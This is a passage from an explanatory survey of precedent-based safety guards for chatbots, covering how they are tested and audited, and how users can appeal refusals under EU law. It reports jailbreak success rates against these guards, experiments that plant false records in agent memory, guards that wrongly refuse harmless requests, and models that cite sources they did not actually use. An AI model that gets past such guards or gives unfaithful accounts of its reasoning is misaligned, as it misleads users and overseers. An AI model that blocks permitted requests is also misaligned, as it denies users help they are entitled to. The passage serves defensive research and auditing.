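In the simulation, every error was reported to the guard. Real users report few errors and have little reason to report some of the worst. For example, a person who wanted to make a neighbour ill and received instructions will not complain. Real reports would therefore be mostly about refusals, and a system that learned from them could become steadily more permissive. A higher confidence threshold for rules that allow requests might help, but Kim and colleagues could not test this properly because most surviving rules already had high confidence.

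The false reports were also unlike real ones. The guard received labels only for its errors, so flipping a label made the report agree with the guard's wrong decision. If the guard wrongly refused the cleaning question, for example, the flipped report gave "refuse" as the correct answer. In a real mistaken complaint, the user usually objects to a correct decision. The experiment contains no such complaints, so it doesn't show how LiSA would handle users who dislike a correct refusal.

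Correct reports can also outvote random errors more easily than shared ones. If a fifth of reports are independently wrong, correct reports on the same subject will usually outnumber them. But a community that misunderstands a policy could send ten matching complaints, which would satisfy the confidence test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that live reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong. Someone other than the user should decide whether a complaint is justified before it counts as a confirmation.

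### Rules that include the harmless case

Membrane, a guard against jailbreaks, puts a rule and its exception in a single entry, called a cell (Choi, Yang and colleagues, *MEMBRANE*, 2026). Each cell names an attack strategy, such as persuasion or encoding, and states when to block a request and when to allow a similar one. For example, a cell about weapons blocks requests that use fiction or research as a pretext to ask for operational details, but allows brainstorming about safety measures.

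A language model writes each cell from a harmful request and a harmless counterpart. For each new request, the guard retrieves similar cells, discards those that don't apply, and makes its decision with the rest in its prompt.

Choi and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time, which gives a second comparison of cases and rules. The table shows results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests to chatbots, averaged over six kinds of jailbreak and the undisguised requests.

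| What the guard could read | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No stored entries | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| Past requests with decisions | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| Cells without conditions for allowing | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Cells with both kinds of condition | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| The same, written from paired requests | 13.2% | 3.7% |
| The same, with unsuitable cells removed | 11.2% | 3.9% |

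Switching from past requests to general cells stopped many more attacks but produced seven times as many false refusals. Adding a place for exceptions barely helped until the system also had harmless requests to put there. This supports Sangfor's practice of pairing new threats with harmless examples.

The low refusal rate is partly due to an easy test, since the harmless counterparts mostly read like ordinary questions. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones, Membrane refused 33.5%, which was still far less than the 56.9% that the same guard refused without stored cells.

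On AgentHarm, Membrane refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, compared with about 28% to 32% for AGrail. Membrane was weaker against attacks that used persuasion, failing to block 53.2% of harmful tasks.

Ming and colleagues object to guards that refine a list of rules, arguing that a truly new attack matches none of them. Membrane's test with unfamiliar attacks partly supports this. When the cells came from five kinds of attack and the guard faced persuasion for the first time, 73.9% of harmful tasks on AgentHarm got through. After the guard learned from a stream of persuasion attacks, 34.5% got through, but false refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. The stream paired every attack with a harmless counterpart, which a real operator would have to write.

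Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same guard on the interactions that produced the cells. The fine-tuned guard let through only 0.9% of HarmBench attacks outside this training material, compared with 12.7% for Membrane as it learned during use. But the fine-tuned guard refused about 18% to 20% of harmless requests, while Membrane refused 4% to 5%. Fine-tuning made the guard stricter on all requests, whereas a new cell affects only requests that retrieve it.

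### Storing policies instead of cases

*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards general rules because it stores no cases. It trains a language model to turn each written policy into eight directions in a 256-dimensional space. The model also turns a user's request and the chatbot's answer together into a single vector of length 1 in that space. The policy's score is the squared length of the part of the vector that lies along the policy's directions.

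In a smaller example with three dimensions, suppose a policy covers the first two and the point is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The score is 0.6² + 0² = 0.36. A score of 1 would mean the point lies entirely within the policy's directions. The guard's verdict depends only on a summary of the scores for all policies, such as the highest score and the average, so an auditor can see which policies contributed. The directions have no names, so an auditor can't tell from them why a particular answer scored highly.

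On five test sets, the largest version of PolicyMem averaged an F1 of 0.887 for unsafe answers. WildGuard, the best existing guard in the comparison, scored 0.863, and Class-RAG scored 0.669. The researchers had trained PolicyMem on labelled examples from the same five collections, which gave it an advantage over the guards they used as released. PolicyMem needed 0.6 megabytes for 77 policies, while Class-RAG's library needed 463 megabytes.

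The operator can add a policy from its description alone. When Bei and colleagues did this with the policies of one test collection, the guard's detection reached 92% of its fully trained level. The guard was much worse at naming which policy an answer had broken, and needed 50 labelled examples per policy to reach 93% of its fully trained level on this task.

This design suits an operator introducing a new policy, but not one correcting a single decision. The cleaning question can't become an entry, so the operator would have to rewrite the policy or use the question as a training example. Neither would give the user a precedent to point to.

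### Revising and deleting entries

The three systems also differ in what happens when an entry turns out to be wrong.

| System | Correcting an entry | Removing an entry |
|---|---|---|
| LiSA | New evidence changes a rule's confidence but not its wording | Rules that fail the test stay in the store unused |
| Membrane | A model writes a new version over the old one | A model can delete a cell that misled the guard |
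| PolicyMem | Retraining can shift every policy's directions | The operator deletes one policy, and the others keep their scores |

Each approach makes auditing harder. Membrane overwrites the conditions that earlier decisions relied on, so an operator who expects appeals must save old versions, as CaseLaw does. LiSA links each rule to all the errors reported on the day the rule was written, so if one report later proves false, the links don't show which rules came from it. Removing a policy from PolicyMem changes the summary, which can change the verdict on a case even though the scores for the remaining policies stay the same.

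LiSA never asks a model to rewrite its rules, which avoids the errors that repeated rewriting can introduce. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without notes. After the model repeatedly updated its notes from the correct solutions, one puzzle at a time, it solved only 10 of the puzzles. When it wrote notes from all the solutions together, it still solved all 19. Models in the study sometimes grouped unrelated puzzles or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A safety rule that lost its "unless" clause this way would block harmless requests, so a rule's original cases should stay in the store.

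Deleting a bad rule may not end its influence either. As Wang, Panaganti and Zhou explain, an agent that follows a wrong rule leaves records of its wrong actions, and a model that later reads those records may derive the same rule again. For example, the rule against asking which substances react could lead a guard to issue hundreds of refusals. If the operator had stored those refusals as precedents, it would have to delete them too. LiSA is less exposed to this problem because it learns from corrected decisions, not from everything the guard decides.

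Wrong entries are also hard to find, because they look like evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports an experiment that planted errors in an AI agent's memory and traced their effect on its answers. Distorted records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. When a model looked for the cause without being told that the answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of these cases. When told, it mostly attributed the error to the step that wrote the answer, since the cited record seemed to support the answer.

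Checking records before they enter the store is worth some delay. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent that added only strictly selected records to its memory improved slowly at first. After about 2,000 runs, it overtook a version whose memory contained only correct records, while agents with looser selection fell further behind.

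## Checking whether the cited case explains the decision

Suppose the guard refuses the cleaning question and cites the neighbour case. The citation could support three claims: the search retrieved the case, the guard would have decided otherwise without it, or the case is a good reason to refuse. A guard can retrieve a case and then refuse because of something else in the request. A case can also change the decision even though it shares little more than vocabulary with the question.

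An auditor can check the guard's log to see whether the search retrieved a case. To find out whether the case changed the decision, the auditor has to alter the case and run the guard again. No experiment on the guard can show whether the case is a good reason for the decision, because that depends on what the policy is for.

### Testing a vote

An auditor has four tests to choose from:

- **Replay:** run the request again with the store as it was at the time.
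- **Removal:** take out the cited case and see whether the result changes.
- **Label reversal:** turn the case's "allow" into "refuse", or the other way round.
- **Replacement:** put an unrelated case in its place.

In the earlier example of CaseLaw's vote, the guard allowed a request by two votes to one. Records 1 and 3 voted to allow it, with similarities of 0.91 and 0.84. Record 4 voted to refuse it, with a similarity of 0.82. Records 2 and 5 missed their thresholds and didn't count.

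Replaying the decision with the old store gives the same result, because the vote is simple arithmetic. If the operator has since relabelled record 3 as a refusal, replaying it with today's store gives a refusal instead. The auditor might then mistake the change in the store for a malfunction in the guard.

The table shows what happens when the auditor alters one record at a time.

| Altered record | Result after removal | Result after label reversal |
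|---|---|---|
| 1 (voted to allow) | Allow, 1–1 with tie-break | Refuse, 2–1 |
| 2 (no vote) | Allow, 2–1 | Allow, 2–1 |
| 3 (voted to allow) | Allow, 1–1 with tie-break | Refuse, 2–1 |
| 4 (voted to refuse) | Allow, 2–0 | Allow, 3–0 |
| 5 (no vote) | Allow, 2–1 | Allow, 2–1 |

Removing any single record doesn't change the result, but removing records 1 and 3 together leaves only the vote to refuse. Either record is enough to produce the decision, so the accurate explanation cites both. An auditor who only removed records one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

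Reversing a record has more effect than removing it because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. But if 16 records split ten to six, no single removal or reversal can change the result, so the auditor has to look for the smallest group of records whose removal or reversal would.

These results assume that removing a record leaves its place empty. In a real store, the next nearest record would take that place. If that record were a refusal that met its threshold, removing record 1 would make the guard refuse by two votes to one. The auditor should leave the place empty to measure what a case contributed, and fill it to see what would happen if the operator deleted the case.

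Replacement adds little here, since an unrelated case would miss its threshold and have the same effect as an empty place.

The same tests work on kNNGuard's weighted vote, where they also measure how much each case affected the score. With these five records, one layer's risk score is 0.39. Removing record 1 raises it to 0.56, while removing record 4 lowers it to 0.27. The auditor would have to repeat this for every layer, but each result is exact.

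### What to log

The operator can replay a decision only if it has saved everything the decision depended on. That includes the version of the encoder, the model that turns text into embeddings. When Chen and colleagues gave Class-RAG a different encoder, its average score on the original and disguised CoPro prompts fell from 0.938 to 0.912.

| What to log | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The request, and the text given to the encoder | A rewritten version may determine which cases are close |
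| Versions of the rewriting model, its prompt and the encoder | A different version can retrieve different cases |
| The store version, with its labels and thresholds | Later corrections would change the replay |
| The retrieved cases, their order and their similarities | A new search may return a slightly different list |
| The full prompt, model version and settings, if a language model decides | The wording and order of the cases can affect the answer |
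| The output, including votes or probabilities and any citation | The replay needs something to match |

Lu and colleagues use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which saves time by not comparing the request with every record and can therefore miss a close one. If the operator rebuilds the search index, the same store may return a different case near the bottom of the list, so the operator should save the list of retrieved cases along with the store.

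### Testing a language model

A language model's answer can vary between runs, so one changed answer after a removal proves little. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the counterfactual attribution score:

score = P(claim | document present) − P(claim | document removed)

For a guard, the verdict is the claim and the precedent is the document. If the guard refuses the cleaning question in 95 of 100 runs with the neighbour case in its prompt and in 20 of 100 without it, the score is 0.75.

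*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version with four runs. To test a guard that refused a request and cited an earlier refusal, an auditor would remove the cited case and run the guard four times. If the guard refuses at most once, the case was influential. If it refuses three or four times, the case was not influential, and two refusals leave the question open.

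Replacing the cited case is more useful when the guard reads past cases in its prompt than when those cases vote on the decision. Removing a case from the prompt also shortens it and changes the mix of labels, either of which might affect the answer. If the auditor substitutes an unrelated refusal and the guard still refuses, the guard may be responding to the presence of refusals in general. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) adds a check for models that read images, counting how often the answer matches the label of the last example in the prompt.

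### Whether models follow the labels of examples

A precedent can bind a language model only if the precedent's label affects the model's output. Early research cast doubt on whether labels have much effect. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 model set-ups 16 examples at a time and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The examples still helped, mainly by showing the models the kind of text to expect, the possible labels and the answer format.

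Those examples were a random sample, whereas a precedent guard retrieves the closest cases. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) showed in *Z-ICL* that random labels did much more damage when the examples were close to the new item. When one example was identical to the new item but had the wrong label, the two models they tested repeated that label 74% and 82% of the time. A close precedent can therefore strongly influence a decision even when the precedent is wrong.

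Following reversed labels is harder because the model has to act against what the words mean. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models did this more than small ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that training models to follow instructions weakened this ability, and further training on examples with arbitrary labels partly restored it.

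Later results on small models conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B was right 66.8% of the time with eight correctly labelled examples and 53.7% of the time when the labels were reversed. The second figure falls between the roughly 66% expected if the model had ignored the labels, which is its accuracy without examples, and the roughly 33% expected if it had fully adopted the reversed meaning.

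*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, reports that even models with under 2 billion parameters learned reversed labels on tasks that included hate speech. The number of examples may matter. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to reverse its labels for sentiment than to adopt a new persona. Four or five precedents may be too few to override a guard's strong prior.

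Class-RAG still flagged most unsafe prompts after the researchers reversed every label in its library. For those prompts, it did not need the refusals it would normally have retrieved to reach its verdict, so citing one as the cause would be misleading.

Models can also follow labels too closely. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight descriptions all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models chose "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. For Qwen3-8B, including one "dog" label among the eight raised accuracy from 0% to 42%.

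These models had no instruction training, and the effect was weaker in at least one that had it. The effect could still occur in systems such as Safety Context Retrieval, which shows the chatbot only refusals. The chatbot might refuse a harmless question because every example ends in a refusal, whatever the cases are about. Replacing the cited case with an unrelated refusal would reveal this, but removing it would not.

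### Citations the model did not rely on

Language models can also be asked to name the cases they used. Most research on whether such citations are accurate concerns factual questions, which a model answers from retrieved passages. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes the main distinction, calling a citation correct if the passage supports the answer and faithful only if the model also used the passage. A model may write an answer it learned in training and then find a passage that fits, which researchers call post-rationalisation. Class-RAG could have the same problem, because its training format puts the verdict before the citation.

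Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation can be changed. They copied four words from the model's answer into a retrieved passage it had not cited, then asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available.

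About one citation in seven moved this way on two of the three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9% did on questions based on other web pages. Three models trained further to search for and give correct answers did no better, so accurate answers don't guarantee faithful citations.

The study also shows why an auditor needs an unedited control. The researchers planted the words in passages that the model had already cited for something else. The model cited those passages again 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them. Without the control, the 79% to 90% rate could be mistaken for a strong effect of the planted words.

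Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a test closer to label reversal. They changed a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the changed fact had used the passages, and one that gave the original had answered from memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

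A common automatic check tests whether the cited passage supports the claim. It did no better than chance at distinguishing claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from passages. Removing one passage and measuring how much less likely the answer became worked only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67. One likely reason is that several passages contained the same fact, just as records 1 and 3 each supported the result of the vote.

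Reversal also has a weakness, because a model may not follow a change that is implausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved a date by two to five years, one model still answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. The largest model often detected the change, and about a quarter of its answers gave the false date but added that the source seemed wrong. A guard may likewise reject a reversed label on an obviously harmful case, even if it relied on the original label. An auditor should therefore combine reversal with removal and give more weight to reversals on borderline cases.

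In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal states from one run into the other to see which affected the citation. An important early step was matching names. For example, the model was more likely to cite a document that mentioned Uganda if the question mentioned it too. The model's internal state when it gave its answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation, so citing may run partly in parallel with answering. The study covers one small model, but a guard that cites the same way could name the neighbour case just because both requests mention cleaning products.

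Newer models are also unreliable at reporting what influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models what their answers had relied on when a user suggested an answer. They scored each model by averaging two rates: how often it credited a suggestion that had changed its answer, and how often it didn't credit one that hadn't. The models scored 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions but also 23% of the others, while nine of the models credited at most 31% of the influential ones.

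Training can improve this considerably. The researchers used removal tests to find what influenced a model's answers, then trained the model to report the result. Four open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. The training covered both retrieved passages and suggestions, and it partly carried over to other kinds of information. Training on suggestions alone made reports about other kinds of information worse, so an operator would need to train and test a guard on precedents specifically.

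It is safer to present a precedent as a cause only after it has passed a removal test. Testing four retrieved cases, with four runs leaving out each one, takes 16 extra runs per decision. That is too many for every request but practical for a sample, or for decisions that users dispute.

### Why similarity is hard to explain

Even when tests prove that a case changed the decision, someone still has to judge whether the case was relevant. In an embedding-based guard, the encoder largely determines which features make two cases similar, and its output doesn't include an explanation.

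In the earlier two-number example, all of the similarity between the cleaning question and the neighbour case came from the second number, which stood for mixing chemicals. A person could see this and object that the score left out the purpose of the question. A real encoder's score can be broken down the same way, but into hundreds or thousands of small, unlabelled contributions, and the meaning of a phrase may be spread over many of them.

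A similarity score depends on what the earlier steps include in the text as well as on the encoder. Lu and colleagues plotted the embeddings from their test of NoteCap, using the same encoder for the original and rewritten posts. Safe and risky posts overlapped heavily in their original form and separated much more clearly after NoteCap rewrote them.

An auditor can find out which words affect the similarity score by editing the request and recalculating its similarity to the neighbour case. For example, the auditor could change "Which cleaning products must never be mixed?" to "Which cleaning products can be mixed to make gas?" If the score hardly changes, the difference in purpose has little effect on the encoder's output. A person still has to decide which words should affect the score.

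### How people respond to similar cases

A cited case is useful to a reviewer only if it helps them recognise a wrong decision, but it could instead make one harder to recognise. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) showed 349 people how a program had classified handwritten digits. Some also saw the three most similar digits from its training data, while others saw unrelated digits. In one mistake, the program had read a 6 as a 0, and the similar cases were zeros that looked like sixes.

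People who saw the similar cases rated the program's mistakes as more correct than people who didn't. On a five-point scale, the ratings were 1.82 and 1.62 in the first experiment, and 1.40 and 1.24 in the second. The difference is small, and most people still recognised the mistakes, which is easy with digits. The cases had no significant effect on overall trust in the program, but they made individual mistakes look more understandable. This could matter more in moderation, where the right answer is less obvious.

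*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 26 participants estimated people's incomes and classified biographies with help from an AI system. When the system showed two similar examples, participants relied less on its wrong predictions and did better than either people or the system alone. When it showed how much each feature had contributed to a prediction, they relied more on its wrong predictions. The sample was small and 42% of participants considered themselves experts in machine learning, so the result may not hold for ordinary moderators. Earlier studies of showing people similar examples had conflicting results.

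One difference between the experiments may explain the benefit. The examples in the 2023 study showed both the system's prediction and the true answer, so participants could see when it had misjudged a similar case. A precedent normally shows only the recorded decision. An operator could run the guard on each precedent, with that precedent's record removed, and show the guard's verdict beside the human one. A reviewer who saw that the guard had misjudged two of the three nearest cases would have good reason to doubt its latest decision.

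Written rationales need particular care because they can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) studied people who made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then change their minds. When the suggestion was wrong and differed from their first choice, people without experience of AI switched to it 40.2% of the time on average, but 73.3% of the time when it came with a written explanation. A fluent rationale in a case record could have a similar effect on a reviewer, even in CaseLaw, where the rationale plays no part in the vote.

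These experiments measured how people judged the decision they were shown, not whether cited cases help people predict the guard's next decision. To test that, an operator could show two groups of reviewers the same 20 decisions, with the cited cases visible to only one group, and ask both to predict the guard's verdicts on new requests. The new requests should include some that the guard gets wrong, because a reviewer who knows the policy could predict the correct verdicts without learning anything about the guard.

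## Appealing a decision and correcting the case behind it

Suppose an auditor's tests confirm that the neighbour case caused the refusal of the cleaning question. To contest the refusal, the person who asked needs notice that a guard made it, a reason specific enough to answer, a reviewer who can change the result, and an outcome that affects later cases.

If a guard passes a request to a less capable model without telling the user, the user may take a poor answer for the best one available. A notice also has to include the facts that decided the case. "Your request breaks our rules on dangerous substances" doesn't give the person any specific reason to dispute. In a better notice, the operator would explain that it once refused to name a mixture of cleaners that would make a neighbour ill, and that the new question also asks which products react. The person can then reply that they want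 to avoid the fumes.

### Distinguishing or overruling the cited case

The user can argue that the cited case differs from theirs, or that the operator decided the cited case wrongly. The first argument is better for the cleaning question, because the operator was right to refuse the request about the neighbour. The reviewer finds that the neighbour case differs, allows the question and adds a record of it to the store. The record includes the reason (the person wants to stay safe), the date, the appeals team as decision-maker, and a link to the neighbour case, which keeps its label.

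The new record also needs a threshold. In the earlier two-number example, the cleaning question was (0.6, 0.8) and the neighbour case was (0, 1). The table adds two later requests.

| Later request | Embedding | Similarity to the neighbour case | Similarity to the new record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drain cleaners must never be combined | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| How to make a neighbour ill with cleaners without breathing the fumes oneself | (0.4, 0.92) | 0.92 | 0.97 |

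Both requests are closer to the new record than to the neighbour case, so a guard that copied the nearest record's label would now allow both. With a threshold of 0.98, the new record would apply only to the question about drain cleaners. The reviewer should therefore test the edit on hostile requests as well as harmless ones. If the guard decides by vote, several older refusals can outweigh one new record, so the reviewer should also rerun the original question before closing the appeal.

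Overruling is for cases the operator got wrong. Suppose a moderator refused in March to say which pool chemicals people should store apart. In June, the guard cites that refusal when somebody asks the same about garden chemicals. The two requests don't differ in any way that matters, so the reviewer can't distinguish them. A senior enough reviewer can overrule the March decision by marking the old record as overruled, which takes it out of later votes, and adding the corrected decision beside it. The old text and label stay in the archive for audits.

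### Reopening decisions that relied on the case

The pool case may have caused other refusals between March and June. If the operator has kept a full log, it can find them in four steps:

1. Search the log for decisions in which the pool case voted or appeared in the prompt.
2. Rerun each decision with the store as it was at the time, changing only the pool case.
3. Reopen the decisions whose result changes.
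4. If any of those decisions has itself become a precedent, correct that record and repeat the search for it.

The last step matters for systems such as CaseLaw, which can add the guard's own decisions to the store. Suppose the pool case contributed to 120 decisions and correcting it changes 40 of them. If two of those 40 had been added to the store as refusals, they would still lead the guard to refuse similar requests after the pool case was overruled. When a language model makes the decisions, the second step requires running it several times per request.

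After distinguishing a case, the operator can do a similar search by adding the cleaning question to the store and rerunning the refusals that relied on the neighbour case.

Courts seldom reopen closed cases after overruling a precedent, partly because people need to be able to rely on a final judgment. This argument against reopening cases is weaker when a guard wrongly refused a request, since few people will have made plans based on a refusal. It's stronger when the correction makes the guard stricter, because it would be unfair to penalise a user for a request that the operator had approved. A chatbot also can't take back an answer the way a platform can remove a post it once allowed.

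Reopening a case must also cover the penalties that followed from it. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy among the reasons for banning an account. Under such a rule, several refusals based on one bad precedent could lead to a ban. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a complete remedy at TikTok, which had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The centre, an independent body that reviews such decisions, found that the content had not degraded anyone in a protected group. It recommended restoring the content and removing the "strike" against the account, and TikTok did both.

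European law gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain, but an operator that deletes requests after 30 days can't reopen decisions older than that.

### Reasons, complaints and outside review in EU law

That deadline comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on content moderation. Three articles in the official text published by the Council of the EU cover most of what a person needs to appeal.

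Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store material that users provide. A hosting service must send a statement of reasons if it removes or demotes a user's content, stops payments, or suspends the service or the account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must name the law or contract term, explain why the content breaks it, give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, and describe how to seek redress. It must be specific enough for the user to seek redress effectively.

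The article doesn't mention precedents. It requires a notice to cite a rule, so citing only a similar case would not be enough. Citing only the rule might not be enough either, because if the guard based its decision on a similar case, that case is arguably among the "facts and circumstances relied on".

Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) defines as hosting services that also spread users' material to the public. Platforms must offer a free complaint system, reverse wrong decisions without undue delay and give reasons for the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so a platform can't leave them entirely to a second guard model. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

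Under Article 21, a user can then take the dispute to a certified body independent of the platform. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. Both sides must cooperate in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement. The user may go to court at any stage.

The three articles provide for notice, reasons and review, but none requires a platform to correct similar decisions after losing an appeal. The platform decides how the outcome affects later cases.

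### Whether these rights cover a chatbot's refusals

The DSA's rules on appeals fit posts better than they fit private conversations. The table gives the likely legal position, including for the AI Act's right to explanation, but courts have not yet settled much of it.

| Provision | Who must comply | Refusal in a private chat | Ban on a chatbot account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Hosting services | Unclear | Yes, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service |
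| DSA, Articles 20 and 21 | Online platforms, except small ones | Probably not covered | Depends on the service's public features |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations using certain high-risk systems | Rarely covered | Rarely covered |

A private chat has no public audience, which a hosting service needs to count as an online platform. Article 17 is harder to rule out. A refusal doesn't remove anything the user posted, but a lawyer could argue that it suspends part of the service because of what the user wrote. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* classes warnings to users as suspensions of the service, but doesn't mention refused answers. The letter covers ChatGPT, a public catalogue of custom chatbots and a developer forum, and says users may challenge "certain" moderation decisions under Article 20.

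Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) takes the position that only some aspects of its chatbot service, Claude.ai, fall under the DSA. It adds that the protections trained into its models also operate in the parts of the service outside the law's scope. On that view, a refusal produced by the model's training could fall outside the DSA's appeal rules.

The European Commission has since placed ChatGPT under stricter supervision by designating it a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, with extra duties by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that the designation rests on the search function and that the status of the chat function is still open. They argue that OpenAI may have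 to include the chat function in its risk assessments as a "related system". Doing so could lead OpenAI to study wrongful refusals as a general risk, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to appeal one.

The AI Act's right to explanation, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* reproduces, is narrower still. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The listed fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, so the right may cover a system that screens job applications but not a chatbot that won't discuss bleach. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't require anyone to reconsider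 the decision.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it before December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026. The law left Article 86 unchanged, but its final text, published by the Council of the EU, postpones the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027. It also exempts systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. For many existing systems, the right may therefore come later or never.

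### How often appeals succeed

Social media users who appeal under the DSA win fairly often. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals since the law took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, from a personal blog, adds up the large platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025.

| Appeals | Number | Decided against the platform | Source |
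|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints, two years to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% | European Commission |
| Internal complaints, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% | Maynard |
| Outside bodies, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases | European Commission |
| Outside bodies, second half of 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% | Maynard |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026, content reviewed | 2,907 | 59% | Appeals Centre Europe |

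These rates cover only the decisions people chose to appeal, so they are not error rates for moderation as a whole. They also vary greatly between services. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints, while the online shop SHEIN did so in 93.5%.

The 85.5% probably overstates how often outside reviewers found a mistake. When a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default. It did so in 72% of its roughly 10,300 decisions, and users won 88% of the time when those defaults are included. In June 2025, it began accepting disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms hardly ever sent the content for these. The centre ruled on the content in fewer than 150 of over 5,000 eligible account disputes, and overturned the suspension in 35% of those rulings.

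A default win may help the user little, since the platform doesn't have to follow it, and the centre still lacks consistent data on whether platforms do. It doesn't help later users at all, because nobody examined the decision to find out which precedent or rule had gone wrong.

Maynard counted only about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints, so an operator that wants to use appeals to find its bad precedents will have to learn mostly from its own reviewers.

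### Precedent at Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews selected moderation decisions by Meta, has an explicit rule of precedent. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019), a ruling binds the company in the case at hand unless carrying it out could break the law. Earlier rulings are "highly persuasive" in later cases when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar, as quoted by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. A future panel can therefore depart from them.

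The rule for Meta is weaker. If the company finds "identical content with parallel context" still on its services, Meta itself must analyse whether applying the ruling to that content is technically and operationally feasible. The rule also doesn't cover posts that raise the same issue in different words, where precedent would be most useful.

The Oversight Board's recent cases suggest that similar mistakes keep occurring. *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes a 2026 decision that groups five removals of posts using slurs in a positive context. Another decision groups four removals of graphic content that people had posted to raise awareness. Both are summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses its decision after the Board has selected a case. Meta's reviewers could therefore recognise the errors once someone pointed them out. The list doesn't record how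 many similar posts Meta later restored, so it doesn't show how widely Meta applied the rulings.

A precedent store could do part of this work automatically, because it is built to find similar posts. A person or a capable model would still have to judge whether the context is parallel.

### What AI companies offer

AI companies mainly describe appeals for accounts. OpenAI lets users appeal a deactivation through a link in the notification email or an online form. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* describes the same email route for warnings. Anthropic has a form for banned users, but they must log in to the banned account to reach it. None of these pages describes a way to appeal a single refused answer. Microsoft refers users to outside settlement bodies only for services it classifies as online platforms, such as the Microsoft Store.

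Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. That is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals, or about 4% of appeals. The rise in the share of successful appeals could mean that more bans were wrong or that reviewers became more willing to reverse them.

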